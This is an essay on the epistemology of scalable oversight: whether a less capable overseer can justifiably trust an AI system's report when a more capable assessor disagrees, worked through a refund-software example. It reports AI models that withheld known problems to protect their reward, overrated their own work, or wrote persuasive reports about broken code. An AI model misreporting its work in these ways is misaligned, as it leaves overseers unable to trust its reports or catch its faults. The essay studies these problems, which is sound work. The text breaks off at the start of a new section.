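# Whether less capable overseers can justifiably trust AI reports when more capable assessors disagree

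## Who is trusting whom, and what would make the trust justified?

An AI system that finishes a task usually also reports on the result, for example that the code runs or that the experiment supports the conclusion. Someone then has to decide whether to believe the report, which is hard for a person who knows less about the matter than the system does. It gets harder when someone more capable than that person reads the same evidence and disagrees with the report, because she may be unable to settle the dispute by examining the evidence herself. Philosophers in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, have debated parts of this problem for decades, mostly with human experts and novices in mind. AI researchers came to it through practical work and call it scalable oversight.

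Scalable oversight means methods that would let a weaker party supervise AI systems more capable than itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on supervising AI with limited human attention, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

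Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before that output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also find no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so as far as the public record shows, people are trusting AI output without that help.

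### The overseer, the reporter and the assessor

Suppose a company runs software that pays refunds to its customers. An AI system, the reporter, changes the code, runs the tests and reports that the changes are safe to release. The overseer is whoever must accept or reject the report. In this example the overseer is an engineer, though it could be a weaker AI system. She reads the report and the test logs, sees that every test passed, and finds nothing wrong.

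The assessor is a person or an AI system better than the overseer at judging what the evidence supports. The assessor reads the same logs and notices two lines. One shows that the test that should catch double payments finished in two milliseconds, too fast to have contacted the database. The other, from a different test, shows the same refund number twice. The assessor concludes that the software has a flaw that could make it pay some customers twice.

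The overseer also had both lines in front of her, but she lacked the skill, or sometimes the time, to see what they meant. So the assessor cannot persuade her merely by handing her a document she hasn't seen.

The better judge of a question is whoever is more likely to answer it correctly, say 90% of the time against 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists the things that put one person in a better position than another to answer a question, including ability, background knowledge, time, attentiveness and freedom from bias. One person rarely has the advantage in all of these. The better assessor in this example is still wrong one time in ten, and may not be better on other subjects. A sportswriter who has written several books on baseball is a better judge than an amateur of who the greatest player was, but may be no better on property taxes. Similarly,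 an AI system could read timing data better than any engineer at the company and know less than the overseer about what the company promised its customers.

Being more capable also doesn't give an assessor the right to decide. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that even an AI system that predicts the results of a choice more accurately than the engineers may lack the authority to make it, because the project's owners are responsible for the costs and obligations. The overseer can therefore still be the right person to approve the release even when she is the least able to judge it.

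Capability also doesn't guarantee honesty. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes users of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, who found glaring problems that the model had failed to flag but identified at once when asked directly. In the article, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, attributes this to reinforcement learning, which trains models to repeat rewarded behaviour. He says it discourages models from pointing out issues in their own work because doing so lowers their reward. Misleading reports could also come from overconfidence rather than lying. The same article mentions a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were.

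An overseer has to ask of any reporter, including an AI assessor, whether it could get the answer right and whether it would tell her if it had. If the assessor's developers rewarded it for every flaw it claimed to find, the flaws it reports deserve less weight than its skill alone would suggest.

### Justification, truth and knowledge

The overseer believes that the changes are safe. Whether she is justified in believing this depends on her grounds, not on whether the code is in fact safe. *Epistemic Justification*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a physicist in the late 1700s who understood Newton's arguments, found them convincing, and heard every other physicist endorse them. He was plausibly justified in believing Newton's theory, which Einstein later showed to be wrong. By the same standard, the overseer could be justified in trusting the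 report even if the software pays customers twice. Her belief would be unjustified if she accepted the report because of her horoscope, even if the code were perfect.

Knowledge requires more than either. On the traditional account, a person knows something when she believes it, it is true, and she is justified in believing it. Philosophers have since produced cases that meet all three conditions and still fall short of knowledge. Suppose someone reads three o'clock off a normally reliable clock that has stopped, and it happens to be three. Her belief is justified, but it is true only by luck. The refund software could produce a similar case. Suppose the repeated refund number is a harmless quirk of the logging and the code is sound, even though the double-payment test never reached the database. The overseer, relying on that test, believes something true on reasonable grounds, but the test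 had nothing to do with her being right.

An overseer's trust in a report is justified if she has good enough grounds to make believing it reasonable, whether or not the report is true. This seems fairer than requiring the report to be true, since she would hardly need it if she could check the truth directly.

An overseer can have such grounds for trusting a report and still trust it for some other reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* describes a man who has strong scientific evidence for evolution but believes in it because his tarot reader told him to. Philosophers say that he has "propositional" justification (the grounds are available to him) but lacks "doxastic" justification (his belief does not rest on them). An overseer fails in the same way if she never opens the file showing this reporter's excellent record on past releases and approves the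 changes because the report sounds confident.

### Inside the mind or outside it

Philosophers have long disputed what makes grounds good enough. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on what is in the believer's mind, while externalists hold that it can depend partly on outside facts, such as whether the process that produced the belief is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* illustrates the difference with two thinkers whose minds are exactly alike. Only internalists hold that the same beliefs must be justified for both.

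Two overseers could read the same report and the same logs, and have the same thoughts about them. The first overseer's reporter is right about releases 99 times in 100, while the second's has learned to write convincing reports about broken code. Neither overseer has a record of how accurate their reporter has been. An internalist must give both overseers the same verdict, but an externalist can say that only the first is justified.

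Laurence BonJour's 1980 example of Norman favours the internalists. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power, or that anyone could have it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was plainly unjustified, despite Norman's reliability. An overseer who trusts a reliable reporter without evidence that it is reliable seems uncomfortably close to Norman's position.

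An example from Amia Srinivasan (2020) supports the opposite view. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a dinner convinced that her friend's father is racist against Arabs. She cannot name anything he did, but he is racist, and she picked up on cues without being aware of them. Srinivasan concludes that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified. Many people would say something similar of a veteran engineer who distrusts a release but can't yet say why, provided her hunches track faults.

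Norman's case weakens externalism less than BonJour hoped, because externalists need not treat reliability as sufficient. Many also require something of the believer. This mixed position suits oversight rather well, because a reporter's reliability greatly affects outcomes, but an overseer with no sign of that reliability can't tell a reliable reporter from an unreliable one.

Internalists disagree among themselves about how much of her own justification a believer must be able to see. In the modest version she needs access only to her grounds. A more demanding version gives her access, on reflection, to whether those grounds are adequate. The overseer is an awkward case for the demanding version. She could read the two-millisecond line as often as she liked and not discover what it did to her case for release. (Where the overseer is itself an AI system, talk of what is in its mind may be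 only an analogy, and reliability is easier to apply.)

### Grounds for doubt

Later information can remove the justification for a belief. Philosophers call such information a defeater and distinguish two main kinds. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and the field's owner then tells her that there are no sheep in it. An undercutting defeater shows that the original ground for the belief is unreliable, without showing that the conclusion is false. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and the superintendent then explains that red lights are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but the visitor can no longer conclude that from how they look.

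In the assessor's two log lines, the repeated refund number is rebutting evidence because it is a reason to think that the software pays twice. The two-millisecond test is undercutting evidence because it takes away the overseer's reason for thinking that the software had passed the check against double payment, though it is no evidence of a flaw.

Defeat can be partial, and it can be undone. If the assessor sounded unsure, the overseer's justification might weaken without disappearing. If she then learned that the assessor had mistakenly opened the logs from last week's build, the objection would no longer count against this release, and her original justification would return.

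Philosophers disagree about whether a baseless doubt can defeat a well-founded belief. Alvin Plantinga thinks it can. In his example, someone who comes to believe, through a cognitive disorder, that his head is made of glass has a defeater for his belief that he is flesh and bone. William Alston replies that a belief needs some epistemic standing of its own before it can defeat a belief that has such standing. Michael Bergmann accepts Alston's point as advice about which belief to give up, but argues that a person who holds the doubt is not justified in the belief it targets. If he is right, an overseer who doubts the reporter because of a baseless rumour should drop the rumour, and until she does, her trust in the report is unjustified too.

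### Known, unknown and hypothetical disagreement

In the example so far, the overseer has heard from the assessor. Often she will not have, and how a disagreement affects her trust depends heavily on whether she knows about it.

In *known disagreement* the assessor objects and the overseer knows it. The objection is now part of her evidence, so it can reduce or remove her justification as well as her claim to knowledge. How far it does so depends partly on what the assessor tells her. If the assessor points to the two lines and explains them, the overseer may see the problem herself. If the assessor says only "unsafe", she has to weigh a better judge's verdict against her own reading. That verdict is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well she reasoned rather than directly about refunds.

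In *unknown disagreement*, the assessor has objected in the review thread, but the overseer has not read the comment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes facts that a believer lacks from doubts that she has. A fact she lacks can stop a justified true belief from counting as knowledge without making the belief unjustified. In Gilbert Harman's case of the unopened letters, you saw your friend Donald off to Italy, and he is there. As a prank, he has arranged for you to receive letters from San Francisco claiming that he is in that city, and they are unopened in your pile of mail. Your belief that Donald is in Italy is true and justified, but some philosophers would deny that you know it, because the contrary evidence was so close at hand.

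The parallel holds only if the release is safe. If the assessor is right about the flaw, the overseer's belief is false, so she had no knowledge to lose. Either way, she is still justified despite the unread comment, at least on an internalist view, since nothing in her mind has changed. Whether she should have opened the thread before approving the release is a question about how careful she was.

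*Hypothetical disagreement* occurs when no assessor has looked, but a capable one would object. It can arise in ordinary work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on how developers review AI-written code, cites studies of code repositories where many changes made by AI agents receive no human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a mid-sized company where management ordered staff to double their output with AI. The review workload rose accordingly, and AI review largely replaced human review.

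The philosopher Thomas Kelly asked in 2005 why only actual dissenters should count against a belief, when it is partly an accident whether a dissenter exists. David Christensen answers, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that possible disagreement shows only that we are fallible, which we already knew, while actual disagreement shows that somebody has made a mistake. He seems right about merely possible disagreement, because if every conceivable objector counted, nobody would be justified in believing much of anything.

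But Kelly also imagines a tyrant who eliminates everyone who disagrees with him, and who gains no justification by doing so. A company that stops asking assessors gains none either. Jonathan Matheson and Brandon Carey go further, arguing that when you have good reason to think a colleague would disagree, her disagreement may count as much as if she had voiced it. On that view, whether the overseer's trust is justified depends on what she knows about the absent assessor. If assessors rejected three of the last ten releases from this reporter after the overseer had found nothing wrong with them, she has a reason to doubt the eleventh before anyone has read its logs.

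## Is an overseer justified in believing a report because it seems right to her?

Suppose that the overseer knows of no such rejections. She has read the report and the test logs, and the release seems safe to her. According to the philosopher Michael Huemer's view, phenomenal conservatism, the fact that it seems safe to her is enough to give her some justification for believing that it is. The view matters for oversight because a less capable overseer often has little else to go on, and because many of the critics' examples involve people who judge evidence badly.

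### Huemer's principle

Huemer first stated the principle in a 2001 book, *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*. He wrote that if something seems true to a person, that gives her at least "prima facie" justification for believing it, meaning justification that holds unless a defeater removes it. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, Huemer (2007) revised the principle to say that a seeming provides "at least some degree of justification" in the absence of defeaters, because he had come to accept that a weak and wavering impression should not fully justify a belief. He also extended the principle to justification in general. The 2001 version covered only beliefs that don't depend on other beliefs.

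In *Seemings and Epistemic Justification*, Luca Moretti works with a stronger version, in which a clear and firm seeming provides enough justification to believe. He thinks most of the debate has been about that version. The difference matters because an overseer has to accept or reject the release, and "some" justification may be far too little for accepting it.

On both versions, the seeming by itself justifies the overseer's belief. She doesn't first have to establish that her judgement is reliable, or even have an opinion about whether it is.

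A seeming is an experience rather than a belief. A straight stick half under water seems bent even to someone who knows it is straight. A seeming also differs from an inclination to believe. An overseer who wants to go home on time may be inclined to believe the release is safe even though it doesn't seem safe to her. Huemer counts perceptual experiences, memories and intuitions as seemings.

In *Seemings and Justification*, Chris Tucker distinguishes seemings from the sensations that accompany them. When he and a stranger look at his wife, they may have the same visual image, but it seems obvious only to him that she is his wife. Similarly, the overseer and the assessor both see "2 ms" in the log line, but it seems obvious only to the assessor that the test never reached the database.

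(An AI overseer that has no experiences has no seemings in this sense, so the principle gives it nothing.)

### The reasoning and its source

A report can seem right to an overseer in at least two ways. She may find its reasoning sound, for example when it argues that a release is safe because the tests cover the ways refunds can go wrong and every test passed. She may also find the reporter trustworthy, perhaps because it writes carefully and admits small problems. A manager who can't read code might trust the reporter without following the argument, while an engineer might follow every step and still suspect that the reporter had left something out.

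Different discoveries would undermine these impressions. The two-millisecond test weakens the reasoning even if the reporter was honest. If the overseer learned that the reporter had hidden a fault last month, she would trust it less, but any step of the argument she could check herself would be as good as before.

Huemer explains the first impression as an "inferential seeming", in which the conclusion seems true because the premises seem true and it seems to follow from them. Trust in a source is harder to fit into his theory. Moretti notes that critics question whether beliefs based on testimony rest on seemings at all. For example, an engineer can accept a colleague's figure for last month's refunds without the figure itself seeming right or wrong to her.

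The overseer may also count one impression twice. In Tucker's example, Bill tells you that there is free pizza on the quad, and then Jill tells you the same. Jill's word reasonably makes you more confident, even if she is only repeating Bill and you don't know it. Once you find out, her word adds nothing. The overseer judges both the reasoning and the reporter from a single text. If the reporter seems trustworthy only because its reasoning reads well, its apparent trustworthiness gives her no further reason to accept the reasoning. The reporter's record on past releases would give her a separate reason.

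### Arguments for trusting what seems true

Huemer directs his internal coherence argument against externalists. Suppose that two reports, one about refunds and one about invoices, seem to the overseer equally sound and equally worthy of belief in every other way. Unknown to her, a reliable process produced the refund report and an unreliable one produced the invoice report. An externalist would presumably tell her to believe the first and not the second. If she did, she would have to admit that she was treating them differently for no reason she could find, which Huemer considers irrational. He concludes that her justification depends on how things seem to her and that the hidden difference cannot affect it.

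Matthew McGrath gives a simpler, related argument. If a claim seems true to you and you have no grounds for doubt, you can believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. Disbelief looks unreasonable without contrary evidence, as does suspending judgement without some sign that the seeming is unreliable, so belief is the only option left.

Tucker accepts phenomenal conservatism but thinks these arguments may show only that the overseer would be incoherent if she considered the question and did not believe the report. He compares her to a man whose ultimate aim is to eat every rock he finds. Given that aim, it would be irrational for him to walk past a rock, but the aim is stupid, so it isn't rational for him to eat the rock either. Someone to whom a claim seems true because of bad reasoning she has since forgotten could be at a similar "epistemic dead end", where no attitude she might take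 would be justified.

Moretti replies that evidence against a seeming's accuracy removes the reasonableness McGrath describes, but wouldn't remove a mere demand for coherence. This reply doesn't seem to work, because Tucker's alternative already requires that there be no defeaters. The coherence arguments therefore leave open whether an overseer is justified in relying on an impression with a bad history.

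Huemer's other main argument is that anyone who rejects his principle undermines their own position. In outline:

1. Apart from cases such as self-deception and leaps of faith, people base their beliefs on how things seem to them.
2. A belief is justified only if its basis is something that can justify it.
3. So if seemings cannot justify beliefs, no belief is justified.
4. The belief that seemings cannot justify beliefs would then be unjustified too.

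Laurence BonJour, who invented the clairvoyant Norman, answers that some kinds of seeming may justify beliefs even if others don't. He counts intuition and introspection among those that do, but not sensory experience. Huemer responds that whatever separates the two kinds must affect what people actually believe. BonJour thinks an intuition justifies a belief only if the claim seems necessarily true. But people believe 1 + 2 = 3 because it seems true, and they would still believe it if it didn't also seem necessary. By BonJour's standard, Huemer says, their belief rests on something that doesn't justify it.

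Peter Markie objects that whether a belief is justified can depend on a condition that isn't part of the belief's basis. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because of how it looks, but the note is worth something only if the mint issued it. Similarly, the overseer's seeming might justify her belief only if she acquired that seeming properly, whether or not she ever thought about how. This objection looks strong, and Tucker and William Lycan, who both sympathise with Huemer's general approach, have distanced themselves from the self-defeat argument.

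Even if the argument worked, it would not settle much about oversight. A critic can agree that everyone must rely on some seemings and still ask whether an overseer may rely on her impression of logs she barely understands.

### Seemings with the wrong causes

Markie's best-known example, from 2005, concerns two gold prospectors, an expert who has learned to recognise gold on sight and a novice who has not. Both look at the same gold nugget in a pan, and it seems to both to be gold. It seems that way to the expert because of her skill, and to the novice because he badly wants to find gold. Under Huemer's principle, both have some justification for believing that the nugget is gold. Markie thinks this is wrong, and proposes that a seeming justifies a belief only when it results from a kind of know-how that the person has.

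We can replace the nugget with a release that is in fact safe. It seems safe to a veteran engineer because she has investigated dozens of payment failures and sees none of their signs in it, and to a new engineer because he wants to meet a deadline. Both would correctly say it is safe if asked, but most people would give far more weight to the veteran's answer.

Prior beliefs can have the same effect as wishes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Susanna Siegel in which Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry, and her belief makes his neutral face look angry to her. If the look of his face then justifies her belief, an unjustified belief has produced its own support. Similarly, an overseer who had decided without evidence that the reporter never makes mistakes might therefore read a strange log line as harmless, and then take the clean-looking logs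 as further proof that the reporter never makes mistakes.

Huemer and Lycan, who defend phenomenal conservatism, don't share the intuition that a wishful seeming fails to justify. They say that when a wishful believer isn't justified in the end, it is because he has a defeater, such as good reason to think that he is unreliable on the subject. Huemer gives a similar reply to another of Markie's examples, in which it suddenly seems to someone that a walnut tree was planted on April 24, 1914. Any normal adult has a defeater here, he says, because she knows that people can't tell a tree's planting date by looking at it.

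Tucker shares the intuition about the wishful prospector but explains it differently. He suggests that the prospector's belief may be justified without being knowledge, even if it is true, or that the prospector may be justified but blameworthy. Matthew Skene suggests that the fault lies in the person's character rather than in the belief. Markie and McGrath reply that Tucker's suggestions don't cover every troubling case, and Tucker concedes that his suggestion about blame needs more work.

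Ruling out every seeming that background beliefs have influenced would not help, because it would rule out the seemings of experts. Tucker gives the example of the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile that isn't a lizard but seems to be one to most visitors, while a zoologist's knowledge makes it seem to her to be a tuatara. The assessor's ability to notice a suspicious test time depends on the same kind of influence.

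An expert can also be better justified than a novice when things seem the same to both. In *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, Declan Smithies imagines an expert and a novice birdwatcher who both see a spotted flycatcher. It looks the same to both, but only the expert knows that spotted flycatchers look like that. Her better justification comes from a belief she already holds. This counts against any theory on which all justification comes from how things seem.

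Huemer and Markie will often agree about an overseer who knows her own limits. If a new engineer knows that he has never diagnosed a payment failure from logs, he has a reason to doubt his impression of these logs, and Huemer counts that reason as a defeater. They disagree about a novice who doesn't know he is one, whom Huemer would give some justification and Markie none. Markie's verdict seems more useful for someone designing an oversight process, since the company needs to know whose impressions correspond to real faults. But the novice can't follow Markie's rule, because his impression may feel just like an expert's.

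### Inferences that only look valid

Michael Tooley's objection concerns reasoning. Suppose someone draws a conclusion from evidence that doesn't support it at all, but the inference looks good to her and she has no reason to suspect it. Because the conclusion seems true to her in light of the evidence, Huemer's principle implies that she has some justification for believing it. But many philosophers would say that a belief based on a fallacy is unjustified.

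The overseer makes a mistake of this kind when she infers from the two-millisecond test that the software won't pay anyone twice, though nothing about the inference looks wrong to her.

One reply is to limit phenomenal conservatism to beliefs that don't rest on inference and set stricter conditions for the rest. For instance, the believer might also have to be justified in accepting her premises. That condition would deal with bad premises but not with the overseer's mistake, because she is right that the test passed in two milliseconds.

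Huemer's bolder reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that such a person is justified and ought to accept the conclusion. If she refused, she couldn't explain why, because she can't see the fallacy and the inference seems to her to have no other defect. Huemer gives the example of a skilled but unlucky mathematician who makes a subtle error in a proof. It would be harsh to call the mathematician irrational for believing the theorem.

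Smithies answers that any theory excusing subtle, occasional errors in this way must also excuse crude, constant ones. One example is the argument that if the code is safe, every test will pass; every test passed; therefore the code is safe. This is a textbook fallacy, because code with a fault that no test covers would also pass. We can imagine someone to whom every argument of this form seems valid and every valid argument seems fallacious. Huemer's principle would count this person as rational for reasoning accordingly, which Smithies finds unacceptable.

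Huemer is right that a person needs some reason to refuse a conclusion, but she can have one without finding the fault in the argument. An overseer could say, "I can't see anything wrong with this argument, but I have approved four arguments like it this year and two of them were bad." That is a good reason for doubt, and Huemer would accept it as a defeater, because his reply applies only to people who have no reason to suspect their own reasoning. His reply therefore gives the mathematician, who has a good record, a much stronger defence than it gives an overseer who knows that such arguments are beyond her ability to assess.

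Smithies also has a deeper objection. He accepts that a perceptual seeming gives a person some justification for believing what seems to be so, but he denies that there are any intellectual or inferential seemings of the kind Huemer needs. Seeing something presents it as there in front of you, and he thinks this is why perception can justify a belief without further support. The feeling that an argument works doesn't present anything in this way, even though people use the word "seems" for both. On his view, the overseer is justified in believing that the log shows "2 ms" because she sees it, but she needs more than her sense that the report's reasoning is sound to be justified in believing that it is.

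### Evidence that her impressions are reliable

BonJour holds that a seeming justifies a belief only if the person also has reason to think that such seemings are usually accurate. Without such a reason, he thinks, it would be an accident from the overseer's point of view if she turned out to be right.

Huemer replies that this requirement leads to an endless regress. If she needs a reason to trust her seemings, she will need another reason to trust that reason, and so on. He adds that BonJour doesn't impose the requirement on intuition, so it is unfair to impose it on perception. He also says he can easily meet the requirement if he is allowed to use his own principle, because when he thinks of examples, such as the table in front of him or 2 + 2 = 4, it seems to him that most of what seems true to him is true.

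These replies may work for seemings in general, but they are much less convincing for a narrow skill such as reading payment logs. The overseer can use memory and simple arithmetic to compare her past impressions of logs with what happened after each release. This doesn't lead to a regress, because she isn't questioning all her faculties at once. Huemer's list of easy examples isn't reassuring here either, because a person can be consistently right about tables and sums and still be very bad at reading logs.

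Probability theory gives another reason to want such a record. In *Not So Phenomenal!*, John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio distinguish the claim that a seeming raises the probability of what seems true from the stronger claim that it raises that probability above one half. They imagine a person who judges by appearance whether people are ill. One person in ten is ill. Ill people seem ill to her 90% of the time, and well people do 10% of the time. Among 100 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill and 9 of the 90 who are well will seem ill to her. When someone seems ill to her, she should therefore be only 50% confident that he is.

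Suppose the same numbers applied to releases, and only one in ten of a reporter's changes to payment code was safe. An overseer who could tell safe changes from unsafe ones with 90% accuracy would still be wrong about half of the changes that seemed safe to her. If a change seemed safe to her, the probability that it was safe would rise from 10% to 50%, which is some evidence but not enough to justify believing that it was safe.

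A defender of phenomenal conservatism might say that the low starting probability is itself a defeater. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio reply that this would make the principle trivial, because it would then amount to the claim that a seeming makes something probable except when it doesn't.

The length of a report matters too. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out that if an object seems red and round, and is independently 60% likely to be each, the probability that it is both is only 36%. Reports on software often contain many claims. If a report made 20 independent claims, and each was 95% likely to be true given how it seemed to the overseer, the chance that all of them were true would also be about 36%. The whole report could seem right to her even though it probably contained a mistake.

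These examples count more against the strong version of phenomenal conservatism than against Huemer's claim of "some degree" of justification. But the weak version also has a problem if a reporter's wrong reports seem sound to the overseer just as often as its correct ones, because a report's seeming sound then doesn't change the probability that it is correct. Huemer can say that she has a defeater once she learns this, but until then he has to grant that the uninformative impression gives her some justification.

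Moretti argues for a more surprising limit. On his view, a person loses the justification that a seeming gave her when she comes to believe that she has that seeming. An overseer who thinks "the release is safe" is relying on her seeming, while one who thinks "the release seems safe to me" is reflecting on it. If Moretti is right, a company that asks its reviewers how a release seems to them may remove some of their justification for believing that it is safe.

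That sounds too strong, because noticing an impression isn't a reason to think it false. A milder claim is more plausible. Once the overseer wonders what caused her impression, she will realise that a well-written report about broken code could have caused it too. She then needs a reason to think this didn't happen, and the impression itself isn't one.

### Do the overseer and the assessor have the same evidence?

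Many phenomenal conservatives think that seemings are evidence. An argument in Elizabeth Jackson's *Against the Phenomenal View of Evidence* makes it hard for anyone with this view to keep the natural description of the assessor as someone who reads the same evidence better than the overseer does.

The overseer believes the release is safe and the assessor believes it isn't. Huemer holds that people almost never form different beliefs unless things seem different to them. Other phenomenal conservatives allow that a belief can rest on further beliefs, but they think those ultimately rest on seemings, and two people who disagree will almost certainly differ in those seemings. If every seeming is evidence, the overseer and the assessor each have evidence that the other lacks, and so do nearly any two people who disagree about anything.

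Jackson thinks the overseer and the assessor could not share their evidence by talking. If the assessor says that the release seems unsafe, the overseer gains evidence about how it seems to the assessor, but it may still seem safe to the overseer. Jackson compares this to the difference between hearing a distant report of an event and witnessing it. As an exception, she allows that two people might have the same seemings and disagree because one of them reasoned badly from those seemings.

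Jackson concludes that seemings are not evidence. Philosophers who study disagreement normally assume that two people can share their evidence and still reach different conclusions, and she thinks it would be very odd if this could happen only when one of them had reasoned badly. Her argument doesn't refute phenomenal conservatism as a whole, because someone could hold that seemings justify beliefs without being evidence.

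If seemings are evidence, the assessor has more evidence than the overseer as well as more skill. They can both see the log line, but only the assessor has the impression that two milliseconds is too short. So the overseer may have responded correctly to all the evidence she had. If the evidence is instead the log itself, she had all the evidence she needed and misjudged it. Engineers who investigated the double payments afterwards would probably say that the evidence was in the logs all along, which favours Jackson's side.

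The assessor is more likely to be right on either description. But if seemings are evidence, the assessor's explanation can point out a mistake and might also give the overseer evidence she lacked, by making the log line look suspicious to her too.

### Before the assessor speaks

Once the overseer has read the report and heard no objection, Huemer would say she has some justification for believing the release is safe. How much she has depends partly on how strongly it seems safe. This is awkward because the release may seem more obviously safe to a beginner than to an expert who knows how many things can go wrong. A fluent report can also strengthen the impression, and developers may have rewarded the reporter during training for seeming right.

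She may also have defeaters already. BonJour holds that an intuition can justify a belief only after reasonably careful thought. Huemer doesn't require such care before a seeming can justify a belief, but he points out that people have good reason to believe that carelessness leads to mistakes, and that this usually defeats the justification for a careless judgement. If an overseer skimmed 3,000 lines of logs in five minutes, the fact that they seemed fine gives her little support for believing that they are.

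An overseer might know something relevant that doesn't come to mind while she reads the report. Smithies describes a hiker whose friend predicts that he can complete a difficult route. The hiker knows that the friend's past predictions have been unreliable but can't recall this at the moment. Smithies thinks the hiker still lacks justification for believing the prediction. If Smithies is right, an overseer who has learned that a reporter tends to overlook database faults doesn't regain justification for believing its report when she temporarily forgets this. That is hard to explain on a theory that counts only how things seem to her at present.

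Finally, an overseer may have some justification for believing that a release is safe, but not enough to act on. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beliefs with very serious consequences may call for stronger justification and more investigation before anyone acts on them. If the change only corrected the spelling on a help page, the overseer could reasonably approve it because it seemed fine. But this change controls refunds, and a mistake could refund thousands of customers twice.

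## Can trust be justified and still irresponsible?

Suppose the assessor has posted her objection in the review thread, and the overseer approves the release without reading it. The AI's report seemed right to him, and nothing he knew gave him grounds for doubt. Some philosophers say his carelessness makes his belief in the report unjustified. Others say it is a fault in his conduct that doesn't affect whether the belief is justified. If the second group is right, a company could preserve its overseers' justification by keeping objections from them.

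### Responsible belief and evidence

Epistemic responsibility means conducting an inquiry with due care. In 1983 Hilary Kornblith argued that whether a belief is justified depends on how responsibly the believer conducted the inquiry behind it. His example is a headstrong young physicist who can't tolerate criticism. After the physicist presents a paper, a senior colleague raises a devastating objection, but the physicist is so absorbed in his success that he doesn't hear it. Kornblith says the physicist is no longer justified in believing his theory.

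BonJour gave a similar explanation of the case of Norman, a clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is reliable. BonJour thought that accepting a belief without any reason to think it true was irresponsible, and that an irresponsible belief could not be justified. An overseer who has good grounds for trusting her reporter but skips the review thread is more like the physicist than like Norman.

The opposing view, evidentialism, is that whether a person is justified in believing something, disbelieving it or suspending judgement depends only on the evidence she has at the time (Feldman and Conee 1985, *Evidentialism*). For instance, nobody's evidence favours an even number of ducks in the world over an odd number, so everyone should suspend judgement about which it is. On this view, it doesn't matter how a person came to have her evidence, or what she would have found if she had looked harder.

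Feldman and Conee's reply to Kornblith depends on what the physicist noticed. If he realised that a colleague was objecting, that fact was evidence against his theory, and he may have lost his justification even though he ignored the details. If he was lost in thought and noticed nothing, he is as justified as he was before the talk. He may lack intellectual integrity, but they treat that as a judgement about his character.

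The Norman case doesn't help much in choosing between these views. An evidentialist can say that Norman is unjustified simply because he has no evidence about where the President is. The case is harder for Huemer, since it presumably seems true to Norman that the President is in New York.

A case about forgetting is a stronger challenge to evidentialism. Alvin Goldman imagined Sally, who learned from an unreliable tabloid that broccoli is healthy and later forgot the source. Replying in *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) accept that Sally was unjustified at first and became justified once she forgot, provided that she is usually careful about her sources. They think she still doesn't know that broccoli is healthy, because she is right by accident. They add that if she had also learned from a good newspaper that peas are healthy, and forgotten that source too, it would be unreasonable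 for her to give up one belief and keep the other.

That last point is fair to Sally, who can't tell the two beliefs apart. But it means that an overseer who accepts a claim from a reporter she has reason to distrust can become justified in believing it by forgetting who made it. A company would want to prevent this by recording who made each claim, whether or not it considered her belief justified.

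### Justified but blameworthy

Tucker suggested that the wishful gold prospector might be justified but blameworthy, and Huemer has defended phenomenal conservatism in a similar way. Critics may suspect that "blameworthy" in this reply is just a new name for what they meant by "unjustified".

Being unjustified and being irresponsible are different faults, because each can occur without the other. *Immediate Warrant, Epistemic Responsibility, and Moorean Dogmatism* (Leite, 2008) describes a man who predicts the outcomes of battles from tea leaves. Everyone in his community endorses the method, and nobody there is in a position to see what is wrong with it. He has done all that anyone could reasonably ask of him, but tea leaves give him no reason to believe anything about battles. By contrast, if the overseer who skips the thread had excellent evidence that the release was safe, she could be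 to blame for her laziness and still hold a well-supported belief.

The reply works only when the believer could have been more careful. Feldman and Conee describe a paranoid man who believes that someone is spying on him because he has a desire for attention that he can't control. They say he doesn't deserve blame, since he can't control the desire, but that his belief is unjustified because he has no evidence for it. Now suppose the desire also makes it seem to him that someone is spying on him. Huemer would say the belief has some justification unless the man has a defeater, and nobody could fairly blame him. Without a defeater, we couldn't criticize him for lacking justification or for being irresponsible, though something is clearly wrong with the belief. The prospector may be in the same position, because people don't usually choose what they long for.

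Blame is also a poor guide to how much other people should rely on someone. Buckley (2025), in *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility*, compares two men who deny that humans are changing the climate. Sam has access to plenty of contrary evidence but doesn't bother to consider it carefully. Doug often researches the question at the library, but his community's leaders have cut off all outside evidence. Buckley thinks Doug isn't blameworthy. Others can still hold him accountable by no longer taking his word about the climate and by being less willing to investigate it with him.

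A company can treat an overseer's approvals in the same way. If she works hard but sees only the logs the reporter selects, her manager has no reason to reprimand her but has good reason to give her approval less weight.

### The umpire's mistaken call

In the cases so far, the believer either missed evidence or had bad evidence. Henke argues in *Responsibility and Perception* that two people can have the same experience and form the same belief because of it, even though only one of them is justified.

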